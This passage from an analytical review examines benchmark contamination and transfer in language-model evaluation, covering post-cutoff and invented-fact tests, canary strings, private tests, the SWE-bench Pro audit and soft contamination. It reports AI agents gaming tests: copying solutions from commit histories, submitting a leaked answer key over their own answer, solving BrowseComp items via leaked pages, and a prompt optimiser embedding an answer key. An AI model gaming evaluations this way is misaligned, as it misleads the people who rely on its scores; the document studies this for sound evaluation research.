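The decline probably exaggerates this inflation, because after the cut-off a model remembers an answer that is now wrong, which is worse than remembering none. The multiple-choice version of the test shows this by including the outdated answer as an option. Mistral-Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated choices rose by more, from 6.4% to 13.3%. To measure reading alone, the builder would need questions for which the model has no old answer to remember.

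Wu and colleagues also call their questions "strictly contamination-free", which is too strong. Wikidata records when a fact took effect, but people often write about it earlier. Clubs announce transfers before the player joins, and companies name a new chief executive months in advance, so text from before the cut-off can contain the answer. The method also works only for facts that a database tracks by date, so it can't produce a new test of mathematics or programming.

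### Unreliable dates and small tests

Stated cut-off dates can be too early or too late. On AntiLeakBench, some models' scores began to fall before their stated cut-offs. Wu and colleagues suggest that events take time to become widely documented, so training data contain little about the last few months before the cut-off. This does no harm to a benchmark that uses only questions from after the stated cut-off.

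Training data from after the stated date are a bigger problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives May 2025 as the end date for public web pages. That date does not cover the model's other training data, which came from contractors, other companies and consenting users or were generated by Anthropic. In the autumn, a contractor could have written a training example based on a competition problem from that summer. Questions written after the model's release are safer, but then no one can report a score on release day.

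New tests also tend to be small. Each AIME set, for example, has only 30 mathematics problems. Gkountouras and colleagues tested their trained models on the 2026 set, leaving out one problem because people disputed its wording. Averaged over 32 attempts per problem, the original model scored 36.1% and three trained versions scored between 35.9% and 37.1%. The researchers treat these differences as noise. When only each model's most common answer to a problem counted, one trained version scored 58.6% and the original 51.7%, a difference of only two problems (17 correct instead of 15).

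For 29 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 29) = 9.3 points

Comparing an old AIME with a new one is even less precise because both scores are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is about 13 points, so the comparison might not clearly reveal a 20-point increase in the old score from contamination. More attempts per problem reduce the noise from random variation in the model's answers, but not the noise from the choice of problems each year. Pooling several years gives more problems, but the older ones may have leaked, as some AIME 2024 problems had.

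### Invented documents

Benchmark builders who invent facts do not have to wait for new ones. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) commissioned 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each on imaginary people, places and events. One is about a ransomware attack on a fictional university. The writers used tools such as random name generators to avoid referring to anything real.

Other workers wrote five questions per document after seeing only a summary, and a third group answered them from the full text. Because the question writers had not read the documents, about a fifth of the questions cannot be answered from the text, and the correct output for these is that the document gives no answer.

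Every model did worse on these questions than on TriviaQA questions, although it had the relevant document both times. TriviaQA's documents came from Wikipedia, and Monteiro and colleagues suggest that the models partly answered its questions from memory. That is plausible, but the two tests also differ in how easily an answer can match the reference. TriviaQA's answers are often just names, and it accepts many versions of each, while a RepLiQA answer may be a whole phrase.

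Invented facts also stop being new once someone shares them. The researchers divided RepLiQA into five sets. They used the first to test models through commercial services in May 2024 and have since treated it as possibly leaked. They released the second in December 2024 and scheduled the others at two-month intervals until June 2025. That schedule has ended, so the test can no longer guarantee that its facts are new to models trained since then.

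Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) automated the process in *FictionalQA*, so they can produce a fresh set whenever they need one. GPT-4o writes 100 short premises for events and expands each into a sheet of names, places and other details. From each sheet it writes news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, and then questions about them. Finally, it tries to answer each question without the document, and the multiple-choice test uses only the questions it could not answer.

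The researchers know which event each document came from, so they can control what the training and validation documents have in common:

| Split | Held out from training | Shared by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A third of the events, with all their documents | Styles only |
| Document | One document per style for each event | Events and styles |
| Style | All documents in one style, such as news | Events only |

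They trained existing models on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text, then gave them the multiple-choice questions. Under the event split, the models improved almost as much on questions about held-out events as on questions about events in their training data, although they should have improved only on the latter. Training on web text alone did not produce these gains, so the fictional documents must have helped.

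Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that stories about different events overlap more than intended, and they also found many duplicate questions. GPT-4o generated the whole dataset, so the names and plots it often uses may make the right option easier to recognise. Shared templates cause the same problem, which arises here even though the dataset was designed to have no factual overlap with anything else. Anyone using the dataset to measure how many facts a model learned should subtract the gain on held-out events from the gain on trained ones.

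More fantastic facts would be harder to guess but would make the documents less realistic, which is why Kirchenbauer and colleagues avoided science fiction. A model has learned a lot about universities and ransomware, so it can sometimes guess what happened at a fictional university. This background knowledge is useful in real work, and a test that filters out every guessable question no longer rewards it. Invented documents are therefore best for testing whether a system can read or learn from a text, but they can't test its knowledge of real medicine or history.

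### Closed tests and canary strings

A builder can also keep all the questions private, or publish some and withhold the rest, as with MMLU-CF. Web crawlers then can't collect the unpublished questions. But many models run only on their developers' servers, so the builder has to send the questions there and trust the developers not to train on them. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't help if their sources are public, as with the clinical genomics test written from published case reports. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*, add that private tests make it harder for outsiders to verify results.

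Public tests often include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. This depends on developers running the search and on every copy of the test including the string.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found copies of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam from which users had removed the string. Access to both tests is also restricted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. But anyone with access can upload an unrestricted copy, and some users had done so.

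### Releasing questions without their text

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests in a form that models can answer but cannot learn from. When a language model reads a question, each of its layers stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, which the model consults when it processes later tokens. To write an answer, it needs these vectors and its internal state at the last token of the question, but not the question's text. Pretraining does need the text, because it minimises

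L = −sum of log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

where *x_t* is the actual token at position *t*. The builder would run a widely used "anchor" model on each question and release only the vectors, the last state and the correct answer. Anyone could then test the anchor model without seeing the questions. To test a different model, they would first translate the vectors into that model's own format. With compression, MMLU would take up about 3.7 gigabytes.

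This would probably prevent accidental contamination, since a crawler would find no question to add to the pretraining data. It is less convincing against a developer who wants to cheat. Al-Lawati and colleagues say it also blocks fine-tuning, because fine-tuning requires the full text. But the model can produce an answer from the vectors, and the correct answer is public, so a developer could hold the vectors fixed and adjust the model to make that answer more likely.

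The developer might also recover the question by adding an instruction to repeat it. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest adding noise to make recovery harder, but enough noise to hide a question might also change the model's answer. Translation could also bias the test towards the anchor, the model the builder chose, because any translation errors would lower every other model's scores.

### Do private tests last longer?

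Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how 60 benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the scores of the best models are too close together to tell them apart. For each benchmark, they compared the scores of the first and fifth models, *s₁* and *s₅*, with the standard error of the difference:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The index *S* is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The 56 public benchmarks and the four private ones did not differ meaningfully. Akhtar and colleagues advise builders not to rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful.

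The advice is reasonable, but four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The study also used each benchmark's scores from one point in time, so it did not directly measure how fast any benchmark saturated. Age and test size predicted saturation better than secrecy did, and older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated.

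The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on how the researchers estimated noise. They used the square root of the number of questions, not the full number, so that a few enormous tests would not dominate. For a test with 1,000 questions and top scores of 90% and 88%, the square root gives an *S* of 0.94, while the full number gives 0.13. When the researchers switched to the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though their order changed little.

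More importantly, a private test will saturate without a leak if all the best models learn to solve the kind of problem it contains. A leaked test may still separate the models if only some of them trained on it. The study is therefore evidence about how long a test can distinguish the best models, but it provides little evidence about whether secrecy prevents leaks.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's test of longer programming tasks from public and private code repositories. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

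The reason was an audit of the public tasks, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. After AI agents examined these, a researcher judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the test). Software engineers, five per task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). Some tasks had hidden tests that required details missing from the instructions, and others had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

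A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for such a test. The engineers judged 65.9% of the tasks sound and found lax tests to be the main fault in another 9.4%. A model that passed all of these and nothing else would score 75.3%, or 76.7% by the agents' count. So the best model must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or with missing or misleading instructions.

It may have done so without exposure to the original solution, because some broken tasks can still be solved and a model can sometimes guess an unstated detail. But exposure to the solution would also help. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

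None of this establishes how much of the 57-point rise came from copying or memory, because models also became much better at programming over the same months. Comparing scores on the public and private tasks would be more informative if the two sets are equally hard.

OpenAI's audit could find the faults because the company had the tasks, the hidden tests and the reference solutions. Outsiders cannot check a closed test this way and have to rely on its owner. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write new tasks specifically for testing. Such tasks would have no public solution for a model to remember until someone published one.

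### Finding the answers during the test

An agent that can search the web may find a test's answers online even if its model never trained on them. This can inflate a score in the same way as contamination, though it falls outside the definition given earlier. Han and colleagues at Scale AI call it search-time contamination.

Researchers tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and recorded every page the agents retrieved. For about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face. The rate was 3.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA and about 1% on SimpleQA. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the published one and submitted the published one.

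On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent was about 20 points more accurate on questions it had found copies of. Those questions might have been easier anyway, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, the copies added about half a point to the agent's total score. That is small, but the researchers note that only 2.2 points separated two of OpenAI's models on this test.

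The 3% figure is approximate. The script counted any Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle" as a copy of Humanity's Last Exam, so it would also count a dataset with "athletes" in its address. It ignored copies on other sites. The rate also varies between products. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face.

To look for leaks elsewhere, Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each test's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above those without search. Copies of the tests on other sites may explain some of the fall. But the filter also removed later pages with legitimate information, and some pages lacked the dates it relied on.

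BrowseComp tests whether agents can find hard-to-locate information on the web, so search cannot be turned off. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on this test after a better detection method flagged 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. When the company blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points.

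When Anthropic made the same correction for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents got only five of 11 flagged questions right on the second attempt. The share of flagged questions that agents can answer without a leak varies between models, so rerunning the questions is fairer than marking them all wrong or all right. But rerunning corrects only for detected leaks, and Anthropic's first detection method missed some in both models.

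## Does a gain on source-disjoint questions show transfer?

A gain on source-disjoint questions shows transfer if nothing has leaked and the gain is too large to be luck, because the system has then learned something that helps with questions from new sources. What it learned may be narrow, such as the format of the benchmark's answers, or broad, such as how to check a claim against evidence, and either would raise the score.

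To tell them apart, researchers have to change more of the test. A source-disjoint split by itself tests only transfer to new items of the same benchmark, which share the old items' format, style and kind of problem. Researchers can also change a requirement in familiar items so that the usual solution no longer works, or use benchmarks of the same skill written by different authors, with their own formats and scoring rules.

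### Practising on half of a benchmark

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied how semantic duplicates in training data affect scores. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the training item poses a more general problem. Using an embedding search and language-model judges, they examined all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. They found duplicates for 75.9% of programming-contest problems from CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, the test of short Python programs.

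Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data. But errors by the judges could make the figures too high. Each problem had up to 500 candidate matches, and one false match was enough to count it as duplicated. If the judges wrongly accepted one pair in 500, they would find a "duplicate" for 63% of the problems that had none. Such errors cannot explain the MBPP result, because the judges accepted about 40% of a random sample of its closest matches, but the CodeForces figure is less certain.

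To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers divided three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half (the "seen" items), then tested it on the original items of both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark in each case:

- TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries
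- ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles
- HumanEval for MBPP

For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on training items that had similar embeddings to the test items but were not duplicates. These are the percentages of correct answers, with ranges where the researchers tried several kinds of training item:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
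|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar items | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar items | – | 22.9 | – |
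| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar items | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Training on half of MuSR raised the score on the other half by 20 points or more, as much as on the half used for training, so almost none of the gain came from remembering particular stories. But the model's score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalisation*, a gain that extends to new items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. A source-disjoint split would not reveal that the gain is shallow, because the two halves already have no story in common.

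It is hard to say how shallow the learning was. Olmo 3 scored only 28% on TrueDetective before fine-tuning, and guessing gets about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The training items also came with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and the researchers found that a better teacher produced larger gains, so Olmo 3 may have learned something general about reasoning through a long story. The comparison with similar items is weak for MuSR too, because Olmo 3's data contained nothing much like these stories, and the closest items had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4.

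The results on MBPP were different. Exact duplicates raised the score by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, so most of that gain was memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points, and also raised the HumanEval score by 11.7, so practice for MBPP helped at least as much on HumanEval. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, suggested that these duplicates were varied enough to require some generalisation. The HumanEval gain is about twice its standard error, so luck may also have contributed.

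On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates helped on both halves, but semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that these puzzles and their solutions had become too different from the test. But Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data already included at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, a mistake its developers have since fixed, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model. ARC-Challenge is also a poor choice of related benchmark for logic puzzles because it covers school science. The researchers acknowledge these problems and recommend choosing a related benchmark that is from the same field and on which the model scores well above chance.

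### A smaller dose of duplicates

In ordinary training, duplicates of any one test item are rare. From the MBPP search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that each item had about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each, of which 500 were semantic duplicates of MuSR stories, four for each story in the seen half. For comparison, they trained each model on 10,000 examples without duplicates. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models led the clean ones by these numbers of points:

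| Model | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The 11.4-point lead for Olmo 3 probably overstates the benefit of the duplicates. After five passes, the clean and contaminated models did about equally well on the unseen half. The clean model then fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, which accounts for 6.4 of the 11.4 points. The Qwen results are stronger evidence, because the clean Qwen models improved during fine-tuning and the contaminated ones still did better. The contaminated Qwen3 model also improved modestly on TrueDetective, so some of its learning extended beyond MuSR.

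Four duplicates per item may be realistic for simple Python exercises, but this is less clear for MuSR. One in 20 training examples in this experiment was a MuSR-like story, whereas the researchers found none in the part of Olmo 3's real data they searched. They also caution that pretraining on far more data may have different effects from fine-tuning, and they describe benchmark gains as confounded rather than illusory.

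The earlier version of the paper reported some higher figures. Its abstract listed a gain of 13 to 19 points on unseen items in this experiment, compared with 10 to 11 in the revision. Its text listed the leaked share of ZebraLogic as 70%. The figures for CodeForces and MBPP did not change.

### Training on the test task

A model can also benefit from training on questions that resemble the test's but don't duplicate them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines what happens when developers use their knowledge of popular benchmarks to choose training data. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions because MMLU is a multiple-choice test. This isn't contamination, as long as the added questions aren't in the test and don't give away its answers. It may even be good practice, since users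 also ask multiple-choice questions.

Unequal practice with the question format distorts comparisons between models. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 60%, and only A has practised on multiple-choice questions. To correct for this, the researchers fine-tune every model on the same practice data before testing it. If A then scores 72% and B 71%, nine of the ten points in A's original lead came from unequal practice.

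Equal practice helps because practice has diminishing returns. As a simple approximation, a model's score is

S = a + g(p)

where *a* is its score without practice and *g(p)* is the gain from *p* practice items. Suppose two models have the same *a* but have practised on different numbers of items, *p₁* and *p₂*. After both practise on another *q* items, the difference between their scores is

g(p₁ + q) − g(p₂ + q)

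If *g* levels off, this difference approaches zero as *q* grows. The method works less well if practice helps some models more than others, or if the added practice data suit one model better.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it on MMLU and GSM8K. Newer models had outscored older ones trained with the same amount of computation, but this advantage largely disappeared after the fine-tuning. Some abilities that had seemed to emerge only in large models also appeared in smaller ones.

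The adjusted scores are useful for comparing how well models learn, or how good their general training was. Someone choosing a model to use as released should still look at the ordinary scores, since the extra practice is part of what they are getting. The method also requires fine-tuning each model, which some developers do not allow.

### Rules that carry over to new topics

Comparing one model before and after it learns avoids the problem of unequal earlier practice. Lumer and colleagues did this with their research agent, whose reward rose by 0.202 on the questions used to pick the prompt but by only 0.079 on new topics. When they repeated the optimisation with two other random seeds, reward rose by 0.290 and 0.147 on the selection questions and by 0.130 and 0.112 on new topics. The agent improved on new topics in all three runs, though by varying amounts.

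The winning prompt contained an answer key, but the memorised answers do not seem to have caused the gain. When the researchers wrote 96 new questions about the training articles, the reward rose by 0.071 for the articles whose answers were in the prompt and by 0.154 for the others. If the memorised answers had caused the gain, the first increase should have been larger. Across successive versions of the prompt, those with a larger share of memorised answers did tend to score higher on the selection questions (a correlation of 0.83). This could easily have misled the researchers about the cause, because the optimiser had added useful rules in the same series of edits.

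A shorter version of the prompt left out the answer key and kept only the general rules, such as putting the answer first and making one claim per citation. On 100 questions about new topics, the gain was 0.047 with this version and 0.083 with the full prompt. The rules may therefore account for more than half of the gain, but the share is very uncertain because the 95% interval for the shorter prompt's gain runs from −0.011 to 0.106.

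The optimiser found transferable rules only when it received separate comments on links, relevance and factual support. In two runs where it received just an overall score, the average reward fell by 0.021 on new topics but rose by 0.040 on the selection questions, so a builder without a separate test set would have reported an improvement.

All of these tests used the same article collection and a similar scoring system. One learned rule was to cite only web addresses in the collection, which would make no sense for an agent that searches the whole web. The agent also improved when judged by another company's model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the gain was not specific to OpenAI's judges. But that check covered only 12 questions, and the study did not include another benchmark of citation quality.

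### Facts taught by other questions

Transfer is easier to interpret when researchers know what a system needs to carry over. They know this in *Living Context Graphs*, where other questions teach every fact that a test question needs. Besides the 57 test questions mentioned earlier, the study has 89 test questions about two other databases. One fact its system learned is which column contains a trading card's "set number", which it can use for any question that mentions a set number.

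The system answered 20 of the 146 test questions correctly before learning and 53 after learning from 353 other questions. To test whether copying from similar questions would work as well, the researchers gave the model the five most similar learning questions and their correct database queries for each test question. It answered at most 35 correctly. Similar examples can therefore explain part of the gain, but the stored rules helped with questions that the examples did not.

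When the researchers also let the system learn from the test questions, it answered 87 correctly. Learning from the other questions alone thus produced about half of the achievable gain (33 of 67 questions). Without a filter to reject bad rules, the system stored more rules but answered only 29 test questions correctly.

One author labelled the facts in a single pass, so some test questions may need a fact that no learning question taught. That would make the system's transfer look worse than it is. But the learning conditions were more favorable than in ordinary use, because the system could try each learning question up to ten times and was told when its answer matched the correct one. Genloop, the company that developed the system, also ran and funded the study.

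This is transfer between questions about the same database. A split by database would probably have shown little or no gain, because knowing where to find a card's set number doesn't help answer questions about medical records. Such a result would mean only that the knowledge the system gained was specific to one database, not that it had memorised its questions. That knowledge may be enough for a company that wants better answers about its own data.

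### When a new habit looks like a skill

A system can also improve on new items by adopting a habit that suits the test. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can choose correctly between relying on an outside tool and relying on their own memory. They split 575 factual questions into two parts, keeping all questions based on the same fact in the same part. They fine-tuned each model on one part and tested it on the other, then swapped the parts to test every question on a model that had not trained on it.

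Fine-tuning on correct responses made Mistral-7B keep a correct answer more often when the tool was wrong (53.4% of cases, up from 10.9%). But it also made the model accept the tool's answer less often when the tool was right (57.9%, down from 86.0%). The model seems mostly to have learned to distrust tools. A test with only faulty tools would have made this look like excellent transfer.

Llama-3.1-8B is a better example of a transferable skill. It kept 31.6% of its correct answers when the tool was wrong, up from 17.1%, and still followed correct tools about 93% of the time. Varlamov and colleagues also tested the models on questions from other datasets and describe the transfer as "positive but partial". Benchmark builders should therefore test models on cases where the most obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer.

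### Altered coding tasks

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, applies this idea to programming agents. It changes the requirements or starting code of tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, and updates the tests and reference solutions to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. An agent that has learned the original task too specifically may act as if nothing had changed.

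DeepSWE should be fairly resistant to contamination. According to the research group Epoch AI, its 113 tasks are original, and their authors have never submitted the solutions to the software projects concerned. Agents also work without internet access. In their own test of 89 original and altered tasks, the researchers behind *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found these success rates:

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
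|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

They conclude that the models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. But the altered tasks may also be harder, because the agent can fail the added requirement. If the original work were as easy as before and the agent met the new requirement in 82% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, DeepSeek's score would fall from 75.8% to 62.2% and Kimi's from 83.8% to 68.7%. Both figures are close to the actual results.

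A reference model would help to separate the two explanations, as it does for old and new question sets. The two drops differ by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance with 89 tasks. The comparison also cannot reveal overfitting that both models share. Experienced programmers who had not seen either version could test whether the altered tasks take longer or cause more errors.

The kind of mistake an agent makes can be more informative than the number of mistakes. An agent that leaves out a new requirement may just have been careless, but one that follows an old requirement missing from its current task must have learned it somewhere else. In the audit described earlier, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests. When Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker edited a task file to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the old one. This is much stronger evidence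 of memorised test content than a lower score on altered tasks.

### What counts as generalisation?

Progress on many benchmarks doesn't settle whether models are learning general skills. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension of "general capability" accounts for most of the variation in benchmark results, because models tend to improve on many tests at once. A broad skill that transfers between tasks would produce this pattern, but so would developers collecting more training data for every popular kind of task at the same time. Experiments such as the one with MuSR can better distinguish these explanations, because researchers change the training data for one benchmark and measure how scores on another change.

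Researchers also disagree about how much this distinction matters. Spiesberger and colleagues hold that a model shows general reasoning only if it performs well on problems far from anything in its training data. By that standard, the 20-point gain on MuSR stories is weak evidence of generalisation, even though none of those stories was in the learning set. A gain on a benchmark of unfamiliar problems would be better evidence, if researchers could show that the training data contained nothing similar.

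To show transfer, test problems must be far enough from the training data, which is hard to establish. Outsiders usually can't inspect that data, and there is no agreed measure of how far is enough. If the problems are too far from it, the test may no longer measure the same skill. For example, logic puzzles and school science may require different skills.

On the other view, developers can legitimately make a model more useful by training it on common tasks. A programmer who wants help with routine Python functions gains little from knowing whether the model could solve a new kind of problem. Better scores on new items of a familiar kind are good evidence that the model will help such users, provided that the items resemble what they ask for. Spiesberger and colleagues concede that this objection to their approach is valid, but reply that people who rely on it should say that they no longer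 keep training and test data strictly apart. They add that even excellent coverage may not be a practical substitute for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Coverage can also make a benchmark less representative. Suppose an office assistant has to handle 50 kinds of task, and a benchmark includes five of them. The developer collects training data for those five, which raises the model's success rate on them from 60% to 80% and leaves the other 45 at 60%. The benchmark score rises by 20 points, but if all 50 kinds are equally common, the average success rate in the office rises by only 2. A gain on a source-disjoint split would be evidence that the model had improved at the five tasks, but not that it had improved as much at office work in general.

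The two views therefore support different claims about the same result. If the aim is coverage, Lumer and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that the optimised prompt improves citations on new topics in the same article collection. Showing that the agent has become better at citing sources in general would require tests with another collection and another scoring system. Showing that its research skills as a whole have improved would also require tasks that reward something other than citations.
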